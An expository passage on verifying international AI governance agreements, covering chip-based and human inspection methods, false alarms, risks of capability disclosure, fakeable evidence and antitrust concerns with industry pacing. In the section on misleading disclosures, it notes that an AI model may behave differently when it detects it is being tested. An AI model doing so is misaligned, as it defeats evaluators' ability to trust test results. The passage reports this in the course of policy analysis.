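In the 2025 report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues, a group led from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, point out that governments may refuse an agreement if they cannot tell whether others are complying. They think that governments could eventually check compliance with several kinds of agreement on large-scale AI, but that the stronger methods need more research first.

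*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent ways to check how developers use thousands of advanced chips. One depends on security features built into the chips, and two on separate monitoring devices that inspectors would attach to them. The other three depend on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Engineers have not yet built some of the technology, or tested it against people trying to defeat it. The report calls for significant progress on a list of research problems before governments rely on these methods with confidence.

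Using several independent checks makes each one's weaknesses matter less. If each of six methods had a 50% chance of missing a violation, and their failures were unrelated, all six would miss it only 1.6% of the time. But the failures would probably be related. A government that hid an entire site from inspectors would escape every method that works only on declared chips, and might have to worry only about whistleblowers.

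More checks also produce more false alarms. If each of the six methods wrongly signalled a violation 5% of the time, there would be about a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. Rivals that started racing at the first alarm would soon ruin the agreement. They would need a way to investigate alarms, as American inspectors did when they visited the Soviet exercise near Minsk, and they would have to agree on it before the first alarm, while neither side suspected the other.

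Verification has limits that better equipment will not remove. Inspectors can confirm how a country uses the chips it has declared, but they can never be certain that it has declared them all. They can measure a training run more easily than an improvement in methods, so a country could keep its promises about compute and still make rapid progress. They also cannot measure whether a government would break the agreement next year. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a hostile partner could use cooperation to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in jointly developed infrastructure. Each side would want to examine any shared device thoroughly, which takes time.

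These limits matter less if the aim is only to detect a large violation early, as it was for the American negotiators of the 1987 missile treaty. In AI, a large violation would mean having enough secret compute to overtake everyone else, and that amount shrinks as training methods improve.

### How disclosure could backfire

Disclosure may make a race more dangerous if it reveals that the race is closer than the competitors thought. The leading American companies already test one another's products, hire one another's staff and announce when they think they have caught up, so most of them probably assume that their rivals are close. Publishing one more test score would change little. The danger is greater between the United States and China, because some American officials think their country has a comfortable lead. Evidence that China had nearly caught up might lead them to loosen safety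 rules, as Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts for a leader whose lead has shrunk.

For this reason, governments may do better to start with disclosures about conduct and safety, and to compare capabilities only after they have some agreement on how to respond. They could also share sensitive figures privately. The public alarm over Sputnik and DeepSeek began with news that specialists already had, which suggests that publicity can speed up a race even when officials learn nothing new.

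*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models a more radical form of disclosure, in which every company publishes its capability findings as soon as it makes them. No company can get ahead, so none gains by rushing. The companies slow down to the pace they would have chosen together, and take 69 months instead of 18. This works because they share the discoveries themselves, whereas a published score only tells each company where it stands. The paper acknowledges that real companies publish late and keep some research private, and that publication also helps foreign rivals. A government worried about China would therefore probably forbid this kind of openness, even though it is the only kind that ends the race in the model.

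A developer could also make misleading disclosures. It might publish only the scores that suit it, as Khrushchev advertised the rockets that worked, or announce a pause while continuing elsewhere. It might cheat on tests, as Volkswagen did by programming its diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and pollute less during them. An AI model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, even if its developer did not program it to.

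A disclosure that can be faked can still help, as the stag hunt from earlier shows. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, a side holds back only if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will too. Suppose it starts at 60%, and a rival that really intends to hold back shows convincing evidence of a pause 90% of the time. If a rival that intends to race could fake the same evidence half the time, seeing it raises trust to 73%, which is enough. If the racing rival could fake it 80% of the time, trust rises only to 63%, and the side still races. The evidence is enough only if a racing rival could fake it no more than about 68% of the time. So an imperfect inspection can persuade a nearly trusting side to hold back, but an easily faked announcement cannot. If disclosures are routine, a missing one lowers trust, to 23% in the first case.

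Disclosures that are difficult for a company to make convince rivals more than easy ones. An unannounced visit to a project the evaluators choose is much harder to stage than a published chart, but it is also much harder to persuade a company to accept.

Critics of pacing also worry that companies may use safety as an excuse to limit competition. Fudenberg and Koh cite warnings that government intervention could mainly protect today's leading companies and their profits. The concern is reasonable, because a cartel needs the same information that would reassure a rival in a race. Companies that secretly agreed to delay better products could use notices of large training runs to help detect whether a member was about to cheat. Customers would bear much of the harm. The slower pace in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* maximises the companies' joint payoff, and the paper notes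 that this calculation leaves out the benefits to consumers, who would wait more than four years longer for the most advanced systems.

Competition law has usually tried to limit collusion by encouraging companies to share only old, aggregated information. For years, American officials told hospitals that they could safely share data on prices and wages if a third party collected it, it was more than three months old, and it combined figures from at least five providers. Officials withdrew that guidance in 2023, partly because they thought it had become too permissive. Rivals trying to restrain an AI race instead need recent information about each company.

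A trusted evaluator could reduce the conflict by telling competitors only whether each company had kept to the agreed pace. Its reports could be a day old and would contain no prices, product plans or test scores. The legal problem would remain, though, because competitors would still be agreeing to hold back their products. American companies that did this without the government's approval would risk breaking antitrust law, even if the agreement improved safety.
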